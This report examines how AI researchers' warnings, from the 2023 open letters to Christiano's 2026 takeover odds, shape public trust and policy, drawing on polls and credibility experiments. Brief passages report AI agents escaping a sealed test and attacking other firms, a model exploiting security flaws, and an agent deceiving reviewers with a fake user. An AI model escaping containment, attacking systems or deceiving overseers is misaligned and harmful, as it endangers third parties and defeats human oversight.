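# How prominent scientists' public warnings affect trust and policy on advanced AI

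## What have AI researchers warned of, and what could a warning change?

Since 2023 many of the researchers who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) have warned publicly that it could escape human control or kill large numbers of people. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, gave one of the bluntest warnings on 9 November 2026, when he began a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". The Canadian journalist Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano meant AI systems with goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano thought it fairly likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. He put the odds of one within three years at "something like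 a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can.

Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* describes him as the founder of the Alignment Research Center and a former technical director of the US government's AI Safety Institute. Earlier, at OpenAI, he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI.

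His host was Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies current AI systems and who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports him saying in Toronto that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

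On a podcast a week after the first lecture, Christiano estimated the risk of AI takeover over the coming year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as seeing "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more if developers race ahead without precautions. A steady 10% a year adds up to about 27% over three years, so the coin-flip estimate assumes either that developers race ahead or that the danger grows with time. Christiano said in Toronto that much of the risk lies further out. On the podcast he also called on companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security can keep thieves from taking the results, which might need six to twelve months of work. He stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and conceded that few people share this view.

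A risk statement is a scientist's public claim that a technology may cause serious harm, whether in a signed letter, an interview, testimony, a lecture or a resignation. The stated outlook is what the scientist says about how likely, how soon and how bad the outcome would be. Christiano's opening sentence included loose odds and a date, while most of the collective statements of the preceding years included neither.

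### The collective statements, 2023 to 2026

The first of them, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Companies and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities and liability for harm. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, lists 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, was an early signatory, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice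 from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach and asked people to sign a single sentence. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and grouped that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, lists Hinton and Bengio as signatories, along with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The signatories asked for no particular measure, which is probably why people with such different interests could agree. The statement concerned an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The centre's headline described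 the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had endorsed a claim about its priority, not its size.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand than before. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly backs it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. So did politicians and media figures who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, according to the institute's newsletter, which put the total at almost 65,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's site later showed 134,015 signatures.

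By the summer of 2026, warnings were coming from inside the AI companies amid a run of alarming events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the sequence. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost twenty years. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test and attacked at least two other firms over the internet.

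One week after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI. The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day of release and counted 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, while 267 withheld their names. The programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

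The signatories were careful to ask only for the means to slow down, and took no position on whether to use them yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes tools for a slowdown should one ever become necessary. CNN's wire report, which ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), left out this condition, at least in the headline, and so attributed to the employees a demand they had not made.

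Some of their employers made the same call six weeks later. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the July incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that firms in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk wrote that they agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac,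 2026). Hinton called the warning sensible.

### What a warning contains

These texts all count as warnings, but their contents differ. A risk statement can include a finding or other fact, a probability, a date, a value judgement or a policy demand, but few include all five.

| Statement | Factual claim | Odds | Date for the harm | Value judgement | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI is starting to rival humans at general tasks | None | None | Unelected technology leaders must not decide such matters | Six-month pause or a moratorium |
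| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | None | None | The risk deserves global priority | None specific |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None in the statement proper | None | None | The public's consent should count | Prohibition until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Companies believe they may be close to automating AI research | "A real risk" | None | Society may need to buy time | US support for tools to slow development |
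| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | AI progress has sped up sharply since the summer | None | 6 to 12 months until a swarm might seize the internet | More prudence is due, even at the cost of speed | Outside evaluators, then coordinated limits |
| Christiano, November 2026 | An AI agent deceived people to get through a test | "High"; a coin flip at full speed | Three years | A takeover would end human self-determination | Halt work on algorithms until security improves |

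People check each part of a warning differently. Other researchers can examine a finding, such as the test Christiano described in Toronto, in which an agent posted malicious code and then invented a second user to vouch for it. Anyone can check a predicted date once it passes. A probability is harder to check, because if Christiano says 10% and the year goes by quietly, that doesn't show he was wrong. The number also isn't based on a record of past cases. Hinton told Australian radio in September that experts are guessing by instinct, and that the honest range lies somewhere well above 1% and well below 99% (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

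A computer scientist has no more authority on value judgements than anyone else. Policy demands also draw on knowledge that few AI researchers have, such as knowledge of competition law or of what China might do. Amodei's record shows that a researcher can accept the risk but reject a proposed remedy. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but wrote in 2026 that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

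Audiences often hear only part of a warning and fill in the rest. Wells subtitled his account "AI will probably kill most of us" and attributed the thought to a top researcher. But Christiano's coin-flip odds were for a takeover, with many deaths a likely consequence. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, though the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below one half.

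### Scientist or advocate?

Scientists' public statements can range from reporting a test to demanding a prohibition, and scholars of science policy have tried to classify the roles scientists take. In 2007, the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles, which *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) also uses. The Pure Scientist does research and leaves its use to others. The Science Arbiter answers questions from officials or the public but sticks to the facts. The Issue Advocate argues for a particular choice, while the Honest Broker of Policy Alternatives sets out the range of choices and lets others decide.

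In 2014 Simon Donner, a Canadian climate scientist, instead proposed a continuum from science to advocacy, with judgements about what the evidence implies in between. Advocacy here means going beyond findings to say what government, companies or the public should do. Van Sebille and colleagues cite both writers for the clearest sign of advocacy, a statement of what one "should" do or would prefer.

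Christiano's opening sentence in Toronto answers a factual question without saying what anyone should do. The closest role is the Science Arbiter, but the fit is poor because an arbiter reports what the evidence has settled, and no evidence settles the odds of an AI takeover. On Donner's scale, the sentence is an expert's judgement and belongs some way in from the scientific end. Christiano went on to say in the same lecture that people should work hard to prevent a takeover, and within a week he was acting as an Issue Advocate, telling companies which research to stop.

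*Pacing the Frontier* is a stranger case. Its signatories asked a government to act, which in form made them advocates, well along Donner's scale. But they asked for a wider set of options, which is the aim of an Honest Broker. They were hardly disinterested, since 98% of the people on akrolsmir's list worked for the four employers with the most names on it, all companies whose work those options would slow. A reader can take that as testimony against interest or as an attempt by the leading firms to shape the rules. It is unclear from the text alone which reading is right.

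### From a warning to a rule

A researcher who warns the public usually hopes that something will happen as a result. Between the warning and a binding law lie roughly six steps:

1. Attention: people hear of the warning.
2. Belief in the risk: they come to think the harm possible or likely.
3. Support for a policy: they favour a particular response.
4. Salience: they give the issue weight against others, for example when they vote.
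5. Official action: a legislator or agency holds a hearing, writes a letter, drafts a bill or issues an order.
6. A rule in force: companies must obey it, and someone can penalise them if they do not.

The last two make up policy uptake, the use that officials make of a warning or its proposals.

Attention is the easiest of the six to demonstrate. Amodei published on Saturday, and by Sunday the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah had reported the news in *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). An insurance trade magazine carried Hinton's reaction the day after. When the pause letter's six months ran out, its organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. They may have been right, but a conversation is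 only the first step, and the experts they quoted that September were still calling for regulation.

Finding out whether a warning changed people's beliefs requires measurements from before and after it. The press release for the extinction statement cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already thought that AI threatened humanity's future. A similar figure a month later would not have shown whether the statement had persuaded anyone. Accepting a danger also does not determine which policy a person supports, as Amodei's view of the 2023 pause shows. People may still doubt that the proposed response would work or that anyone could carry it out. Researchers call confidence on those two points efficacy.

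Expressing support in a survey takes no effort, and someone who favours strict AI laws can still vote on rents and wages. The number of people a warning influences also shrinks at each step between hearing it and voting. If, for illustration, half the public hears a warning, half of those people believe it, half of the believers back the proposed law, and half of the backers care enough to base their vote on it, the warning changes the votes of at most one person in sixteen.

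At the fifth step, a few hundred officials matter more than millions of citizens, and they respond to donors, courts, rival countries and each other as well as to voters. They can also act before the public takes an interest, and without a petition. Axios reports that Anthropic's disclosure about its model's capability in April 2026 pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

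Even officials willing to regulate may appeal to companies rather than make a rule. On 4 September 2026, lawmakers behind what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) urging the companies to work together. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Companies' agreement to slow down may not change what they do, either. Two months after their chief executives endorsed a slower pace, Christiano expected AI itself to speed up progress further (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

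Success at a late step also does not prove that the warning caused it. The lawmakers' letter cited the incidents, describing the AI models' behaviour as a "warning shot". *Pacing the Frontier* came out seven days after OpenAI's disclosure, so both could have contributed to a rise in public concern that August. Their effects are hard to separate using polls and news coverage.

### Credibility, trust and survey experiments

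Researchers use experiments to isolate the effect of a message, and most of these experiments measure how the audience judges the speaker, which comes before any vote or law. Credibility is the audience's judgement of a particular speaker's competence, honesty and good will, while trust in scientists is the willingness to rely on scientists as a group. One can change without the other. A listener may find Christiano able and sincere and still distrust AI researchers in general because so many of them work for AI companies. A researcher's blunder can also damage that person's credibility without reducing trust in the profession.

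In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different message and compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior opinions, so researchers can attribute a difference in answers to the message if it is larger than chance would produce.

In January 2025, Van Sebille and colleagues had 1,002 Dutch adults read a short text, attributed to a fictional professor, on why replacing garden tiles with plants is good for the climate. Half read a neutral version of 331 words. The others read a 425-word version in which the professor also told everyone to get rid of their tiles. Within each half, some readers saw a bar chart and others a stock photograph. All of them then rated the professor on nine statements about competence, integrity and good will, using a seven-point scale. The researchers had predicted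 no difference, but readers found the advocating professor somewhat more credible, especially in his care for society. The choice of picture made no detectable difference.

The appeal raised the speaker's standing, but in the same questionnaire, people who had read it were no more likely to feel called to act than those who had not. With about 500 people in each group, though, chance can produce a difference of up to six percentage points, so the study could have missed a small effect.

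The study's other limits are common to the method. Participants read one text once and answered straight away, whereas a warning about AI reaches people over months, along with rebuttals and jokes. The researchers recorded stated attitudes but did not check behavior. The professor had no reputation to lose, no employer with money at stake and no past predictions to check. The researchers chose garden tiles partly because few people argue about them, so the result is a weak guide to how people would respond to a demand that the world's richest companies stop their main line of research. They also asked about trust in scientists before showing the text, so they could not measure whether the professor's advocacy affected that trust.

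The experiment also did not isolate the effect of advocacy. The professor who told readers what to do also admitted uncertainty and mentioned that he had torn up his own tiles, and any of the three might have won readers over. An experimenter can vary them one at a time by using more groups and more participants, but a scientist giving a lecture delivers them all together.

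## How far does the public trust AI researchers, and does it matter who speaks?

Most people trust scientists, which gives scientists an advantage when they warn the public. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), trust in scientists averaged 3.62, and no country had a low average.

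The twelve questions behind that figure covered four qualities: competence (average 4.02), integrity (3.58), benevolence (3.55) and openness to feedback (3.33). While 78% of respondents thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, only 57% thought most of them honest and 56% thought most of them cared about people's well-being. Only 11% called scientists dishonest, and most of the remainder chose the midpoint. To take a warning seriously, people have to believe both that the speaker can recognise the danger and that the speaker is reporting it honestly, and respondents were more willing to believe the first than the second.

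About 83% of respondents agreed that scientists should communicate with the public, and only 23% objected to scientists advocating specific policies, though it is easier to approve of advocacy in general than of a particular demand.

Cologna and colleagues did not ask about trust in separate fields, and they note that in some countries trust may depend on the discipline. They surveyed people online, and in several countries only in English or French, so their samples there probably overrepresented educated people. People who thought that scientists put too much effort into military technology tended to trust them less, while people who thought that science benefits people like them tended to trust them more. Trust seems to depend on what the work is for as well as how well scientists do it, and this may apply to AI researchers too.

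### Why AI scientists score lower

Americans rate AI scientists well below other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys of a panel of US adults, conducted through the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In March 2023, the researchers asked people which media they followed. They asked 1,538 people about climate science in November 2023, then asked about AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people).

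Respondents rated thirteen statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers grouped the answers into five factors. Credibility covers competence, trustworthiness and shared values. Unbiasedness is whether scientists keep their own leanings out of their work. Self-correction is whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility and prevent fraud. Benefit is how much the work helps the country and the respondent. Prudence includes whether the work has unintended consequences. A higher score is more favourable on every line below, including those about faults.

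| Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| No unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Do not feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
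| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

AI scientists received their lowest score for unintended consequences in both years. Walter and colleagues conclude that concern about these consequences drives the overall difference. The comparison with climate scientists supports this, since unintended consequences show the widest gap (0.66), though the gap in trustworthiness is only 0.01 smaller. Between AI scientists and scientists in general, the widest gap in 2025 was in trustworthiness (0.59), compared with 0.52 for unintended consequences. So people worry about where the work will lead and also doubt the people doing it. They don't seem to find AI scientists unusually arrogant or careless, since the scores for superiority and cutting corners are close to those of scientists in general.

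Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found the same worry when they surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. Of those adults, 69.5% expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones.

AI researchers have themselves warned about unintended consequences, so a person who believes Hinton's warnings has a good reason to call AI scientists imprudent. A low score on this item may therefore mean that a warning persuaded people, and it is not evidence that they will ignore the next one. The Annenberg data can't establish whether this happened, because the researchers did not show anyone a warning and have no ratings of AI scientists from before the pause letter of 2023. Greater familiarity with AI has not improved AI scientists' overall ratings, which did not change significantly between February 2024 and February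 2025 as more Americans took up AI tools.

People who trust science more are not reliably more worried about AI either. Eom and colleagues sorted respondents by the authority they grant to science, a measure that combines trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and confidence that science does good. Among those who granted it the most authority, 74.9% supported AI research, compared with 50.2% of those who granted it the least. But 48.4% of the first group and 52.9% of the second thought AI very or extremely risky for society. If researchers' warnings had influenced people who defer to scientists more than everyone else, the first group should have been more worried. The measure may hide some of the warnings' effect, since it includes optimism about science.

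### Politics

American liberals and conservatives disagree far more about climate scientists than about AI scientists. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. The difference was 0.85 for scientists in general, and for AI scientists it fell from 0.48 in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists but 2% for AI scientists in 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet".

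Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. In the earlier finding, by contrast, liberals viewed AI scientists somewhat more favorably. Listeners' politics may therefore affect whether they notice an OpenAI scientist's profession or employer. As late as October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that almost the same share of Republicans, Democrats and independents (between 84% and 87%) called AI at least somewhat risky for society.

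### Professors, charities and companies

"AI scientist" can mean a professor, a researcher at a charity, an engineer at OpenAI or, to many people, Sam Altman. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that Americans often can't name any living scientist and encounter scientists mainly through the news, films and television. Most people who hear a warning will therefore judge it partly by how a journalist labels the speaker. Christiano has appeared in headlines as an "OpenAI board member", and Wells called him a top researcher. Someone who saw only the first label would associate him with AI companies, although he has spent much of his career outside them.

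The best evidence on which label makes a speaker more trusted comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In it, 69% said they would most trust AI researchers at universities and non-profits, or international bodies, for guidance on AI safety. Because that figure combines three kinds of source, the share who would most trust university researchers alone can be no higher than 69%. The institute published the survey three days before releasing its call for a ban on superintelligence.

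Bryson Gillette's survey report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), lists university researchers first among the trusted sources, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. Among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, the share was 30%, so people who already share the researchers' worry are more likely than respondents overall to distrust anyone's guidance on what to do about it.

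Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. The lowest-scoring group trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers, and company executives and engineers equally, while the highest-scoring group preferred university researchers. The questionnaire may have affected some answers by stating that many AI researchers expect a very fast move from expert-level to superhuman AI, which is itself part of the warning. The statement could favour university and non-profit researchers over companies, but it doesn't obviously favour university researchers over non-profit ones.

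Anthropic, itself an AI company, got a similar result in its polling. According to Leodex's news report *Anthropic Survey*, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI and 15% trusted AI companies. The 15% probably understates how many would listen to a company researcher, because letting someone make decisions takes more trust than believing their account of a risk.

The public trusts the leaders of AI companies least. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them (29% said "not so much" and 45% said none at all), 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The poll came out less than three weeks after Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had called for a slower pace, so the call had evidently not made them widely trusted. Nobody can tell whether it raised trust slightly,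 lowered it or had no effect without results for the same question from early September.

Other pollsters have found much the same. Gallup (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. That question covers any business that uses AI, from banks to shops. In December, Ludwig (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *Key finding* that few Americans are confident that technology company leaders will act in the public's best interests. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) described AI's makers as even less trusted than AI.

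In Britain, too, most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more.

Many people distrust the leaders but share their stated fear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If 73% are concerned and 74% distrust the leaders, at least 47% must be in both groups. When a chief executive says AI is dangerous, these people hear someone they distrust say something they already think. They may have reached that view from other speakers, the summer's incidents or films.

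None of these polls separates a company's engineers from its chief executive, so it is unclear whether the public distinguishes between them. This gap matters because more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They have inside knowledge, as executives do, but less power over what the company does.

### Experiments that change the messenger

Polls record what people say about types of speaker. Researchers can test whether the speaker changes a message's effect by keeping the message the same and varying its attribution. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran such an experiment with 2,142 American adults for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some read a short text about how AI can save energy, others read one about how much energy AI consumes, and a control group read neither. Half of each text's readers saw it attributed to a scientist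 and half to a news outlet. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

The content of the text strongly affected ratings, which averaged 8.5 in the control group. The critical text lowered them by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news, while the favourable text raised them by about 20 points from either source. The source detectably affected only one of the outcomes measured, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

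The critical text also increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, by 5.4 points on average across the two messengers. The scientist's version increased it by 7.6 points, but Brodeur and colleagues did not find a reliable difference between the messengers on this question. Readers of the text also expected AI's effect on humanity in general to be about 10 points worse than the control group did, even though the text had not covered that subject.

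The experiment does not show that anyone can deliver a warning about AI with equal success. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientific authority, and neither messenger had anything obvious to gain. The texts also described electricity use, which engineers can measure, whereas a listener who hears Christiano's odds of a takeover has only his judgement to go on. A speaker's reputation should count more when listeners are less able to check the claim. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the wording made a difference but the choice among four messengers again did not. However, choosing a heating system is closer to the topic of electricity use than to a warning of catastrophe.

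*Data for* (Zhang, 2026), a dataset on who defines the risks of AI, comes from a Chinese experiment that tests more directly whether it matters who speaks. In April 2026, Zhang randomly assigned 635 adults to read an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. The post described either a visible or an invisible risk of AI and was attributed to an AI system, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science commentator. Participants had to keep it on screen for 40 seconds. Zhang measured their trust in science and in AI before and after they read the post, along with their fear of AI and how credible they found the information.

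Unlike Brodeur's study, this design includes AI companies, the speakers with the most at stake. It can also detect whether a warning changes trust in science as well as belief in the message, which neither Brodeur's study nor Van Sebille's garden-tile experiment could do. Zhang's public description explains the method but doesn't report which source people believed. With about 106 people per source, chance alone could produce a difference between two sources of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), so the study would miss an effect as small as the messenger effects in Brodeur's.

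### How perceived self-interest works

People who doubt a warning often ask what the speaker gains from it. The question is sensible because a warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, then hears a warning from one of three speakers.

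| Speaker | Would warn if the danger were real | Would warn if it were not | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains from warning | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 53% |

Listeners learn almost nothing from a warning when the speaker gains by giving it, because the speaker would have given it almost regardless of what they believed. People who stand to lose by warning usually keep quiet, but they are the most convincing speakers when they do warn. Lawyers use the same reasoning when they give weight to an admission that damages the person who makes it. This reasoning works only if listeners know what the speaker stands to gain or lose, and they may get that wrong. It also assumes that the speaker is competent, since a sincere person can sacrifice a lot for a mistaken belief.

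In a May poll of 2,064 U.S. adults, reported in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought that AI companies promote AI to gain more power for themselves and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted scientific and medical advances. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Americans always suspect technology companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

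Bengio, a professor, gains no share of an AI company's profits by warning about AI, and his scientific reputation rests on the technology he is warning about. If the public comes to regard neural networks as a terrible mistake, he shares the blame. His warning is therefore somewhat more credible because it goes against his own interest, though critics can answer that a famous professor who warns of disaster also gets attention, invitations and perhaps research money. The trust that professors enjoy in the surveys probably owes more to their independence from the companies than to any sacrifice. They would belong nearer the first row of the table than the third.

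An employee who resigns visibly gives up a salary, often shares, and access to the most advanced models. By leaving Google, Hinton also removed a reason to slant his statements. In theory, this speaker should be the most believable of the three, because he or she knows the company from the inside and is free to criticize it. But people may also resign because of a quarrel with the boss, a competing venture or a wish to retire, and the sacrifice is smaller for someone who is already rich. Neither Brodeur nor Zhang tested a former employee as a messenger, so there is less direct evidence about this speaker than about the other two.

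The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and stayed in their jobs fall somewhere in between. About a quarter of them withheld their names. This suggests they expected signing to harm them, but anonymity also lets them avoid that harm, and readers can't examine an anonymous signer's motives.

When a chief executive warns that AI might kill people but continues to build it, many listeners think the warning serves the company's interests, even though frightened customers and strict laws are bad for business. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors, and critics allege that large firms want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Continuing to build AI also raises doubts about whether the executive believes the warning. The executive can reply that rivals would build the same thing with less care, but that reply is just as convenient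 for someone who doesn't believe in the danger. By the arithmetic above, the warning should hardly change the mind of a listener who accepts this cynical reading.

The Quinnipiac result fits this account, since three-quarters of Americans still distrusted AI company leaders after several of those leaders had asked for a slowdown. But it doesn't test the account, because nobody compared responses to the same warning from a professor, a former employee and an executive. Unlike the other two, executives can strengthen their case by making a sacrifice that outsiders can verify. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators is an example, if the evaluators get in and are free to publish what they find.

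## Do scientists lose credibility when they call for policy?

Hinton and Bengio have both signed a demand for a prohibition, but a listener who trusts them on neural networks may see no reason to follow them on legislation. Many scientists fear a worse outcome, that people will stop trusting their findings if they ask for a policy. Climate scientists have debated this at length, and most of the experiments on it are about climate science.

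Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews with 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain. Opponents of advocacy feared that politics would bias research, or seem to, and that scientists would misuse their authority by speaking on subjects outside their expertise. Supporters thought that experts have a duty to warn of dangers and to correct people who misuse the evidence. Some interviewees worried more about how their colleagues would react than about the public, because scientists need their colleagues' support to build a career. Experiments on the public can't show whether this worry is justified.

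### Calls for a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the most frequently cited experiment on this question in the summer of 2014. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of the team, describes the method. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The most neutral version reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had recently passed 400 parts per million, and the most committed recommended a specific action, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants.

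Readers then rated Wilson and the scientific community. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016), neither rating varied much between versions. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and the loss was slight. Kotcher's team concluded that people may react more to the particular policy than to advocacy itself.

With about 200 readers per version, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation would be hard to tell from chance. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large loss of credibility, but it could have missed a small one. According to the publisher's release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), Donner, who proposed the continuum from science to advocacy, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as "a green light". He wanted scientists to consider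 the repercussions for themselves, other scientists and the audience.

Several of the same researchers then deliberately varied the policy in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They recruited 2,453 American adults in October and November 2015 and randomly assigned each to one of twelve short newspaper pieces by Dr Wilson. For each of four topics, one version only described the danger, another added a mild proposal and a third added a contested one. The table shows how much each proposal changed Wilson's credibility compared with the description alone.

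| Topic | Mild proposal | Change | Contested proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 | Limits on coastal development | +0.26 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29 | Binding regulation | +0.01 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medical marijuana | +0.17 |

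Four of these eight changes are statistically significant: the loss for compulsory flu shots and the three gains between 0.26 and 0.29. The evidence is strongest for the loss. The three gains are only just significant, and the hand-washing result, which is not significant, is almost as large.

The rating scale had eight buttons, but its labels ran from 1 to 7 and sat between the buttons. Every group saw the same scale, so this fault can hardly explain the differences between groups, but it makes the exact size of a "point" uncertain. Wilson's average rating was 5.77 out of 8, so even the call for compulsory flu shots left him well above the midpoint.

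Controversy alone doesn't explain which proposals hurt Wilson's credibility. Participants rated compulsory flu shots 3.64 out of 5 for controversy and the contested climate proposal 3.51, yet only the flu shot proposal reduced his credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest that a proposal hurts a scientist's credibility more when it intrudes on the reader personally. A vaccine mandate involves everyone's body, whereas few people own land on the coast.

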